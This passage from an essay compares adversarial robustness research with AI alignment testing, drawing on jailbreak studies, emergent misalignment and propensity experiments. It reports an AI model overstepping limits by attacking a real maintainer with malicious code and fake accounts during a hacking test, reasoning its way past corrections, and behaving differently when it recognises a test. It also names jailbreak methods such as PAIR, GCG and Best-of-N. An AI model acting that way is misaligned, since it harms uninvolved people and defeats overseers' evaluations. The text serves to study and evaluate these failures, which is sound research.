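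In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the attacker push the model towards a particular harmful answer, rather than only away from the right one. They attacked four layers at once, each with its own L_2 limit, and chose the limits by trying several values. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against Llama3-8B-instruct.

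| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | With adversarial training on activations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A gradient search finds a string to add (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

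The last column also includes training against changes to the model's word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input, so training against changes to hidden layers may not explain all of the improvement. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The team could still jailbreak the model by hand, for example by posing as a history student asking about Molotov cocktails.

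The method also weakened backdoors when the trainers did not know the trigger. When the trigger, a secret keyword, was present, one backdoored model's replies averaged −7.0 on a safety score. Standard preference training raised this to −1.3, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.8. But when Sheshadri and colleagues used the method to remove dangerous knowledge, much of that knowledge was easy to restore. Repeated training on just two examples closed an average of 60 percent of the gap to the original model, compared with 75 percent without latent attacks.

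Later papers have not settled on a standard radius like the 8/255 used for images. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) attacks only the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements the method with an L_2 radius of 6.0 at the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses the method to stop models from leaking information, sets the radius to 2.0 at four layers in each of three models. Typical activation sizes can differ between models and layers, so a radius of 6.0 in one model need not be a larger change than 2.0 in another. For now, developers tune the radius until training works. Nobody has shown that robustness within a given radius means a model has or lacks a particular goal.

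### Safety basins

The weights determine everything a model does in every situation, so a limit on changes to them seems better suited to goals. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng et al., 2024) measures how random changes to the weights θ affect a model's safety. Peng and colleagues draw a direction d from a Gaussian distribution, move the weights in that direction by a distance set by α, and measure the safety of the result, S(θ + αd). Repeating this for larger values of α shows how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe.

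The region in which the model stays safe is called a safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes safety as holding throughout the basin and then collapsing suddenly at its edge. It measures safety by how often attacks succeed, and estimates the size of a basin by averaging the safety margin over 100 random directions.

A safety basin resembles a perturbation set in having a tested model at its centre and an edge that experiments can locate, but safety here means refusing harmful requests, and a model with a misaligned goal might refuse them too. Distance between weights is also an unreliable measure of how much behaviour changes. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. L_p norms have a similar problem with images, because shifting a picture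 by one pixel can produce a large distance while barely changing how the picture looks.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's behavior far more than random changes to its weights do. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write code with security flaws, without telling the user about them, then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, in which narrow training causes broad misconduct, is called emergent misalignment.

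The change to the weights can be very simple. Developers often adapt a model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a change of limited rank to each chosen weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the change can use. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one change takes 8,192 numbers to specify, compared with almost 17 million for an unrestricted change.

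*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared weight changes of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 in Qwen2.5, a family of open models, after training on insecure code. A lower rank restricts the change more. As the rank rose, broad misconduct fell almost to zero, while the models wrote insecure code more often.

The paper suggests that a low-rank change has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training instead strengthens a "misalignment persona" already present in the model, which takes less capacity and produces some insecure code. With a higher rank, training can build the narrow skill without the persona. The paper found that the shift along the persona's direction also shrank as the rank rose, which fits this account.

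However, a rank-one change can move the weights a short or long distance, just as one pixel can change a little or a lot. The experiment shows that a simple change can have broad effects, but not that every small ball of weights contains a misaligned model.

Other evidence suggests that narrow training changes something the model uses in many contexts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow training and found fairly similar shifts on training prompts and unrelated test questions. The model still misbehaved more on some questions than on others, and the original model's activations could predict which answers would be worse. The effect of a change to the weights therefore depends on what the model had already learned, which the distance between the old and new weights doesn't measure.

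### Why random and directed changes differ

A model with seven billion weights can be changed in seven billion independent directions. A random change is spread over all of them, so the part along any one direction is typically about 1/√7,000,000,000 of the total length, or one part in 84,000. If only a few directions lead to misconduct, even a large random change will hardly move the model along them. Training follows the gradient and can put most of its change into those few directions.

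Randomized smoothing can be used to estimate the gap between random and directed changes. Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and 99 percent of the noisy copies refuse a certain request. The noise in each copy has a total length of about 84,000σ. Cohen and colleagues' formula guarantees that the majority answer of the noisy copies will remain a refusal as long as the original weights move by less than 2.33σ. The guarantee therefore covers directed changes only up to about 1/36,000 the length of the random ones. It applies to the majority answer, not to the original model's answer.

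Szegedy and colleagues had found the same contrast between random and designed changes to images. For weights, *AsFT* (2025) defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of an unaligned version. It found that the safety basin was wide along this direction but much narrower along harmful ones. An average over random directions can therefore make a basin look wide even though a short step in a harmful direction leads out of it.

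A developer could replace the ball with a set that allows large changes in most directions but only small ones in harmful directions. *AsFT* tries to keep training within a basin of this shape, and a limit on movement along the misalignment persona's direction would be similar. Such a set would relate much more closely to conduct than a ball does, but someone first has to find the harmful directions, usually from examples of the misconduct they produce. A misaligned goal that has not yet produced recognisable misconduct may lie in a direction in which the set allows large changes.

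## Changes of circumstance that should leave conduct unchanged

A developer who doesn't know which directions in a model's weights are harmful can change the model's situation instead of its weights. For example, an assistant that would forward a critical message on a Tuesday should also forward it on a Wednesday. This is the closest candidate to the original idea of imperceptibility, because image researchers allowed changes that a person couldn't see, and here a developer would allow changes that a well-intentioned agent has no reason to act on.

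### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test compares what a system does in two versions of a scenario, s and s′, that differ in one detail. For some kind of conduct A, such as deleting a file, the tester compares π(A | s) with π(A | s′), the probabilities that the policy π gives to A in each version. The probabilities should be equal if the detail is irrelevant, and should differ in a direction the tester states beforehand if it is relevant.

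A language model's output is partly random, so the tester has to run each version many times. Suppose a model misbehaves in 15 of 25 runs of one version and 10 of 25 runs of the other. If the true rate were 50 percent for both versions, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five.

The wording of a request, the date and the presence of an observer should usually not affect whether an agent harms someone. It should matter whether the target is a real person and whether the user gave permission. An agent can therefore fail by reacting to an irrelevant detail or by ignoring a relevant one. The second failure is the counterpart of excessive invariance in image classifiers.

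### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills. Its task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Instead, it submitted malicious code to the project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

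Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", so perhaps it took them for characters in the exercise. If so, learning that they were real should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind the institute's post, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's record of its work into a summary, from which the model continues. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words (such as "personas" with "people"), and added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person on the live internet, others that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that the attack would not reach the hidden text. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50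 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its commands.

The team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall with all 16 clarifications in place, and it attacked in all 25 runs. If its true chance of not attacking had been above about 11 percent, this result would have occurred less than 5 percent of the time. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", attacks fell to 3 in 25 runs.

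Mythos 5's conduct stayed the same even though it had registered the new information. The team also asked it directly about the situation, and after about four clarifications it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people.

Each level of the replay changes several details at once, so it is not a strict matched pair and can't show how much any one clarification would have done alone. The summary also still listed the attack among the model's next steps, so the model's own plan conflicted with the corrections. These problems make the cause harder to identify, but they hardly excuse the result, since a well-intentioned agent would have dropped the plan.

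It is less clear that Mythos 5 was competently pursuing a bad goal. If it had cared only about finding the hidden text, it should have abandoned an attack that, according to its own notes, could not lead there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90 percent of its answers Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers keep such files. The team catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting that conclusion. They suggest that training may have rewarded this habit because it helps a model finish tasks, but their evidence is indirect.

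In the same experiment, the team repeated its questions after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although time spent on an attack has no bearing on whether the target is a real person. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen along the way and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in one.

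### Varying twelve details at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied many details independently instead of comparing one pair at a time. They built 11 workplace scenarios in which an AI system can do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. In each run, they set twelve details at random. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted this formula:

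P(misconduct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Each F is one detail, each c is the effect of that detail's value, and b sets the base rate for a given model and scenario. The formula measures effects as odds ratios. A rise in misconduct from 1 to 2 percent counts as about the same size as a rise from 33 to 50 percent, because both roughly double the odds.

The paper sorts the details by whether they would give an AI system a strategic reason to misbehave. The middle column below instead gives a moral verdict on each detail, and several of these verdicts are disputable.

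| Detail | Should it change conduct? | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning | No | Very small effects |
| Amount of unrelated text | No | More misconduct in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's, almost no change in Google's, mixed results in OpenAI's |
| Whether people will review the action | No | Effects seldom large, and inconsistent in direction |
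| Whether the system faces replacement | No | Effects less consistent than those of a conflict of goals |
| An instruction to avoid conduct people would disapprove of | Yes | Among the largest effects |
| A conflict between the system's goals and people's | Mostly no | Among the largest effects, and usually more misconduct |

The date has eight possible values, the tag has eight, and the amount of unrelated text has two, which makes 128 versions of each scenario. This perturbation set is small enough to search completely and requires no norm to define. Varying all twelve details gives about 7.4 million combinations, of which the study sampled an average of about 2,500 for each model and scenario.

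The study also measured average effects, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change in the set. The formula adds up the effect of each detail separately, so it could miss a model that misbehaves only when a particular date and tag occur together, as a backdoored model might.

Matched comparisons can help distinguish a misaligned goal from an ordinary adversarial example. Researchers often find misconduct by adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves. A model that resists shutdown in such a scenario may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may have exploited a weakness that could have produced almost any behaviour. *Propensity Inference* proposes varying whether the model is under threat, since self-protection is a poor explanation if the model behaves the same way in both cases.

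This comparison can mislead if the researcher chose the scenario because it gave bad results. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 percent of the time in every scenario, and a researcher tries 20 threatening scenarios with 20 runs each. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one scenario will produce misconduct in three or more runs. If the researcher picks that scenario, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5 percent, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. To reduce this problem, the team tested its adjustments on random combinations of details and randomly chosen models. It had still adjusted the scenarios to produce misconduct, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary use.

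### Rewording

Changing a single word can matter, as it did in the disk example, even though rewording seems like the change most safely treated as irrelevant. When the AISI team replaced "personas" with "people" before the replay, the new word gave the model information about whether its targets existed.

The wording of a tester's questions matters too. Six of the seven models in the replay's main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that this would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found a clear gap between what models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The two questions sound similar but differ in meaning, since an attack on a simulated maintainer could still hurt someone else. A developer who builds a perturbation set from rewordings therefore has to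 check that each one keeps the morally relevant facts the same.

### Signs that the scenario is a test

A well-intentioned agent should behave the same whether or not anyone is testing it. But signs of a test can also be evidence about what an action would affect. An attack on a simulated target may hurt nobody, so a model that attacks only simulated targets may look worse in a test than it would be in use. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test of its alignment, in which case the test will make it look safer than it is.

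The AISI team points out that even a simulated target can be off limits, because the attacks went beyond the task the model had been given. Models also make mistakes about what is simulated. OpenAI reported that in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, its models voiced the idea that they were in a simulation. An agent that abandons its usual restraint whenever a target seems simulated will sometimes attack a real one.

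The team put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July attack was an isolated case. In each exercise, the model started with a summary of many failed attempts and could attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
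|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because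 in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

A matched pair that differed only in signs of testing could help settle this. *Propensity Inference* comes close by instructing the model, in some runs, to write its reasoning under the tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which is common in published alignment tests. The tag slightly affected misconduct in the most capable group of models.

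That small effect doesn't show that awareness of testing is harmless. A model that has already recognised a test from other clues learns little from a tag, so it may behave well in both versions. In separate work on whether models sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data when prompted to. Until testers can write a scenario that a model takes for real use, they can't compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in a test it recognises.

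Some features that make a scenario look like a test are also what the test is meant to study. In *Propensity Inference*, adding a conflict of goals to a scenario raised the odds that some Claude models would remark that they were being tested, by up to a factor of about two. Such conflicts are probably more common in tests than in ordinary work. A tester who removes the conflict to make the scenario less suspicious also removes the temptation.

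### Deciding which details are irrelevant

Even the date matters in some scenarios. It should affect whether an assistant reminds someone of a deadline, but not whether the assistant hides a message. A developer therefore can't use one list of irrelevant changes for every scenario.

Reasonable people disagree about whether some other details should change conduct, and a consistency test is only as good as the moral judgements behind it. In one scenario from *Propensity Inference*, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The latest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when the scenario contained no conflict of goals. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which the study counted as misconduct because the decision was urgent. But the team concedes that a stronger tension may be a good reason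 to check with the user. If so, the conflict was a relevant detail, and the models were right to respond to it.

### Consistently bad conduct

If a tester had wrongly listed "the target is a real person" among the details that should not matter, Mythos 5 would have passed the test perfectly, because it attacked in every run with or without the clarifications. Consistency alone does not show good conduct, as with the disk agent that deletes every folder.

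Consistency is more informative if someone has already judged that the system behaves well in the starting situation, because that judgment then applies to every changed version in which its conduct stays the same. Changing the situation can expose a misaligned goal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

But a system can also behave well for bad reasons before its circumstances change. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a delivery rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm. Changing the date would probably not reveal a difference in their behavior. Making the attack easier might, and a well-intentioned agent would treat that change as irrelevant too.

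Tests that change relevant details have a similar weakness. A system that wanted only to avoid detection might spare real people because they report attacks, and it would then react exactly as a good agent would when told its target was real. To catch it, the tester would have to vary the chance of detection while keeping the harm the same.

UK AISI has warned that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. *Propensity Inference* varied whether misconduct would achieve its purpose and found small effects. But its cues were often subtle, and the team doesn't know whether the models believed what the scenarios implied about their chances of success. The changes most worth testing are those that should not affect a model's conduct but would if it had a bad goal, so a tester has to guess what that goal might be before choosing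 them.

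## What is lost without a perturbation set, and whether the robustness record still applies

A norm ball lets testers search for failures without a theory of what causes them. Testers who have to guess a model's bad goal before testing for it lack that advantage. The ball also limits the search, provides correct labels, and makes it possible to compare defences and refute claims about them. None of the candidate equivalents for misaligned goals does all of this.

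People have attacked and defended language models for years without a perturbation set or any other agreed limit on the attacker. Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper (posted in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Most of their evidence is about people who misuse a model, not about models with bad aims of their own, but in both cases testers have to recognise bad conduct without a labelled original to compare it with.

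### Judges in place of labels

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the network's answer differs from the label on the original picture, so checking it takes one comparison. With a language model, someone has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful. Early papers checked whether the reply contained certain phrases, and most researchers now use another language model as the judge. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence can also score almost perfectly by filtering replies with a model similar to the judge, because both miss the same harmful replies.

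Leo Schwinn's group measured how often such judges are right in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. People then rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts.

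The team compared four published judges with these human ratings on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the attacker simply made the harmful request, one judge was right on as few as 45 percent of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58 percent of those from the larger Gemma-27B.

These figures would be too pessimistic for ordinary replies, because the sample was unusually difficult. People rated only replies that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, since most of the others were obvious refusals. But whether an attack counts as a success often depends on difficult replies like these.

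If the judge is unreliable, a longer search for harmful replies also finds more of the judge's mistakes. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to the characters of a request, collects up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the model never says anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Ten thousand replies will then contain about ten false alarms, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000, so the tester would almost certainly report that the attack had worked. With images, the tester can check each error exactly, so a longer search finds more real errors without this problem.

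To correct for this, the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also rated harmful. For example, if an attack appears to work on 90 percent of requests but people rate only a quarter of its flagged replies harmful, the corrected rate is 22.5 percent. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Collecting more flagged replies for each request worked better. If a quarter of flagged replies are really harmful and the errors are independent, a set of ten will include at least one harmful reply 94 percent of the time.

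Even perfect judges would need a definition of harm. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it didn't run. Although sensible for measuring willingness, this standard is a poor measure of danger. Another team could reasonably count only instructions that would work and get a different success rate from the same replies.

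Machine unlearning, like jailbreaking, has lost a clear definition of success. The term once meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on a particular example, and Rando and colleagues note that exact methods exist for this. Developers of language models now want to remove whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology, and it isn't clear exactly what the model should still know afterwards.

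Misaligned goals would be harder to judge than harmful replies, because a model can show the same restraint out of concern about harm or because of practical obstacles, as apparently happened in UK AISI's hacking exercises.

### Searching without a boundary

An attack on an image follows the gradient of the loss. Attackers of language models have to choose among separate tokens instead of slightly adjusting pixel values. They also have no formula for harm to differentiate, so they often optimize a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says this sometimes works, but a model that resists it might still answer the same question asked another way.

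Rando and colleagues report that people still found worse failures by hand than automated searches did. People used role play, persuasion and conversations over several turns, which are hard to optimise automatically. That comparison comes from a 2024 study, so it may no longer hold now that AI agents can run the search.

A better search would still not give the tester a lower limit on robustness. With images, an attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a certificate can give a lower one, so researchers can sometimes bracket the true value. But a certificate has to cover a defined set of inputs, so a tester without such a set can't produce one.

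The proof in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) has the same limit. For attacks that make small, local changes to a text, Maloyan proves that a system's vulnerability is at most 1 − R, where R is the average probability that its decision stays the same under such changes. If R is 0.95, for example, the vulnerability is at most 5 percent. For attacks that are not local, Maloyan has only a model calibrated on experimental results.

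Schwinn and colleagues include certificates and simple sanity checks among the things lost without a perturbation set. A tester who attacks an image classifier can increase ε until the classifier has to fail. If its accuracy stays high, the attack must be faulty, which is how Mądry and colleagues spotted an impossible result. This check isn't available for prompts, because although a longer prompt may make a jailbreak easier, no length guarantees that one will succeed.

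Some attackers can also change the model itself. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a network to be inaccurate. But someone who wants dangerous knowledge from a language model may be able to extract it by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). To test a defence against this, researchers have to search over changes to the weights, and Rando and colleagues point out that a model often has a thousand times as many weights as input values.

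### Comparing defences and refuting claims

*RobustBench* can rank image classifiers because it tests every entry on the same images, with the same ε and attacks. Two papers on jailbreaks may use different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. They may not even test the same model, because companies update their products without announcing it. A safety score also means little without a usefulness score, since a model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score. For image classifiers, accuracy on unaltered images measures usefulness, but a general assistant has no single task on which to measure it.

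Researchers can restore some of this comparability by agreeing on tools and data. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a shared toolbox for such research, and Schwinn's group used its versions of the attacks in their audit. They also published a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most often right. Even on these, the judges' average accuracy was 70 percent. Keeping only requests that are easy to judge also risks leaving out subtle harms such as propaganda.

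Vague safety claims are hard to refute. "This model cannot be jailbroken" is precise enough that a single counterexample would disprove it, but most models would fail that standard. "This model is hard to jailbreak" is more realistic, but too vague for one successful jailbreak to refute.

A developer could limit the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change. For example, the developer might claim that ten experienced testers, given a week and full access to the model, will not obtain working instructions for a certain weapon. The contest to tell birds from bicycles used a similar limit of 90 days. Such a claim can be refuted without a perturbation set, but it may become outdated when attackers learn new methods or get better tools. A certificate for a norm ball also holds against future attacks that stay inside the ball.

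### Whether losing the limit is a bad thing

One reply is that the norm ball was always a toy problem, and researchers have merely moved on from it. Rando and colleagues accept part of this. They think showing that an attack works is useful when the danger is clear, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. A company that learns of a jailbreak can act on it without knowing how it ranks against other attacks.

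It is less clear that work on the real problem amounts to progress. Newer models are generally harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues distinguish making failures rarer from removing the worst ones. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred, most users are much safer, but someone who can make a million attempts may still get them.

Companies also rely on several layers of defence. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers refusal training, separate monitors for inputs and outputs, probes of a model's activations and monitoring of user accounts. Gleave says that testers can usually still jailbreak the model itself, but that getting past the monitors is harder. These layers protect users, but they make it harder for outsiders to find out which part of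 a system works. Rando and colleagues worry that secrecy about the layers will also hide their weaknesses.

Another reply is that language models may be easier to defend, because they only have to avoid certain outputs. Carlini's *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* mentions a different possible advantage, which is that a picture may have a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand tokens, each from a list of about 100,000. But the number of possible inputs doesn't settle whether language models are easier to defend, since there are about 10^5,000 texts of a thousand tokens and roughly 10^3,780 pictures in the usual ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph.

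Carlini's larger worry is that defence may become easier while evaluation becomes harder. He says he can find out within two days whether a defence against adversarial images works, but doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model. A developer might then solve the problem without being able to show it, and buyers and regulators could not tell that developer from one who had not solved it.

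### Choosing a narrower problem

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study smaller, formally defined problems. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar case and suggest testing whether a model can protect a hidden key. Researchers would then check whether a reply reveals the key instead of whether it is harmful. A program can mostly do this, but it might miss a key that the model spells backwards or gives away in a riddle.

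Attacks on agents provide more natural examples. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. If the instructions tell the agent to email the attacker, the tester can tell whether the attack succeeded by checking whether the agent sent the email. But the search still has no natural limit, because the attacker can write anything.

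The board game Go shows that exact evaluation is possible without a limit to small changes. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. The rules of Go determine which moves are allowed and who has won, so the test didn't need a norm ball or a judge.

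Similar tests are possible for misaligned goals in small worlds. In CoinRun, anyone can see whether the agent picked up the coin, and the game limits where the coin can be. But the results may not carry over, just as solutions to the norm-bounded problem had not by 2018. A developer might teach an agent to find coins anywhere without learning how to give an assistant good aims.

Schwinn and colleagues promised a retrospective on their proposals after a year or more, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The audit of judges supports their concern about measurement, though it doesn't show whether working on narrower problems has led to better defences.

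### From an easier problem to a harder one

Carlini told alignment researchers that their problem is harder than the one his field faced, and that they perhaps have less time to solve it. The inference is that if thousands of papers could not make image classifiers robust, even with labels, a fixed ε and a gradient to follow, then alignment, which lacks all three, will go worse.

Some researchers see a deeper similarity between the two problems, which is why Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli call adversarial examples a warm-up for alignment. Nobody can precisely define a cat or good conduct, so developers try to convey both through examples. A model trained this way can match people's judgement almost everywhere and still have rare failures that a search would find. If the two problems are alike in this way, vision is a good place to practise, because it has better tests and people rarely disagree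 about the answers.

The inference assumes that the vaguer problem contains the precise one, or at least the same obstacle. But a vague problem can be easier to solve than a precise one. Nobody has a formal definition of a good summary, yet language models write good summaries, while small changes to pixels still defeat the best image classifiers. Carlini himself suggests that the image problem may have been too hard, since the attacker knows everything about the model and can alter every pixel. He advises alignment researchers to choose a problem that does not include adversarial examples as a special case, which would be useless advice if every version of alignment included them.

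Greater ability might also remove the obstacle, since some failures come from a model's poor understanding of its task. The Go result is evidence against relying on this. FAR.AI chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they train to beat opponents and search ahead before each move. But KataGo remained vulnerable even with ten million steps of search. This shows that superhuman play can coexist with serious weaknesses, though KataGo is one narrow program from several years ago, and much more general systems may not have such weaknesses.

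The inference holds best for alignment methods in which one system learns to satisfy another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the system that acts in the world the main system and the systems that help train or check it helpers. It rates the risk that the main system will exploit its helper as high when the main system learns from a reward model, and as low to medium when it imitates examples. These ratings are subjective, but the difference makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards the main system for any output that the reward model overrates. A developer who uses it therefore faces something close to the adversarial problem. Imitation creates less of this pressure, but it also tends to limit the system to roughly human performance.

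### Whether good conduct needs a worst-case standard

Robust accuracy counts a failure even if no one would ever come across it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that good values do not have to meet such a standard. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner criticises alignment proposals that depend on "robust grading", a way of scoring an agent's plans that stays accurate however hard the agent looks for flaws in the scoring.

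Turner's main example is an agent meant to make diamonds. A developer could build it to search for the plan that a grader predicts will produce the most diamonds. The agent would then aim for a high score from the grader, and a plan that fooled the grader would meet that aim as well as one that produced real diamonds. Turner is 95 percent confident that any grader for such a task can be fooled by plans that have nothing to do with diamonds, because there are so many possible plans and the agent may be far more intelligent than the grader.

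Turner would rather have an agent that cares about diamonds. Such an agent also compares plans, but it is looking for ways to make diamonds, and a high rating is only a by-product. It has no reason to look for plans that exploit errors in its own judgement, because a plan that fooled it would leave it with fewer diamonds. People mostly behave like this too. For example, someone who wants an enjoyable evening thinks of a few options and picks one, without searching all possible plans for the one that would most distort their sense of fun.

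An agent of this kind could have weaknesses it never encounters or learns to avoid. A person who gambles badly can stay out of casinos without overcoming the weakness. If aligned agents can do the same, the history of adversarial examples is mostly about a standard they don't have to meet.

Turner also rejects the idea that a reward function has to state the goal perfectly. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to resemble it. On this view, a reward function matters for the habits of decision-making it reinforces during training.

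The argument assumes that training can produce an agent that cares about roughly the right thing, and that nothing will then search hard for the places where its values are wrong. But the agent might do that searching without meaning to. Suppose its idea of a diamond includes glass with a thin diamond coating. Coating glass would then be an excellent way to make diamonds by its own standards, and it would not be fooling itself. Its designers would say it had found and exploited an error, as an agent that optimises a faulty grader does.

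A defender of Turner's view can reply that having different values doesn't mean searching for the largest possible difference. Two people who value education for slightly different reasons will both usually study. The coated glass is dangerous only if it is much easier to make than real diamond and the agent thinks of it, whereas an agent that cares only about a grader's score has a reason to look for every such substitute. Without that incentive, disaster is less likely but still possible, and how much less likely depends on how wrong the agent's values are and how widely it searches for plans.

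The more serious objection is about how the agent gets its values. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* agrees with Turner that an aligned main system with exploitable weaknesses need not be dangerous, but warns that weaknesses in its helpers can prevent it from becoming aligned. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), also from FAR.AI, similarly argues that a student model puts adversarial pressure on the model that grades it, so more robust models should reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

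Turner would answer that rewards have to be good only in the situations that arise during training, which is far easier than being right about every possible plan. But human evaluators made an error during training when they rewarded the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball. A developer who follows Turner's approach therefore still has to notice such errors before they shape what the agent cares about.

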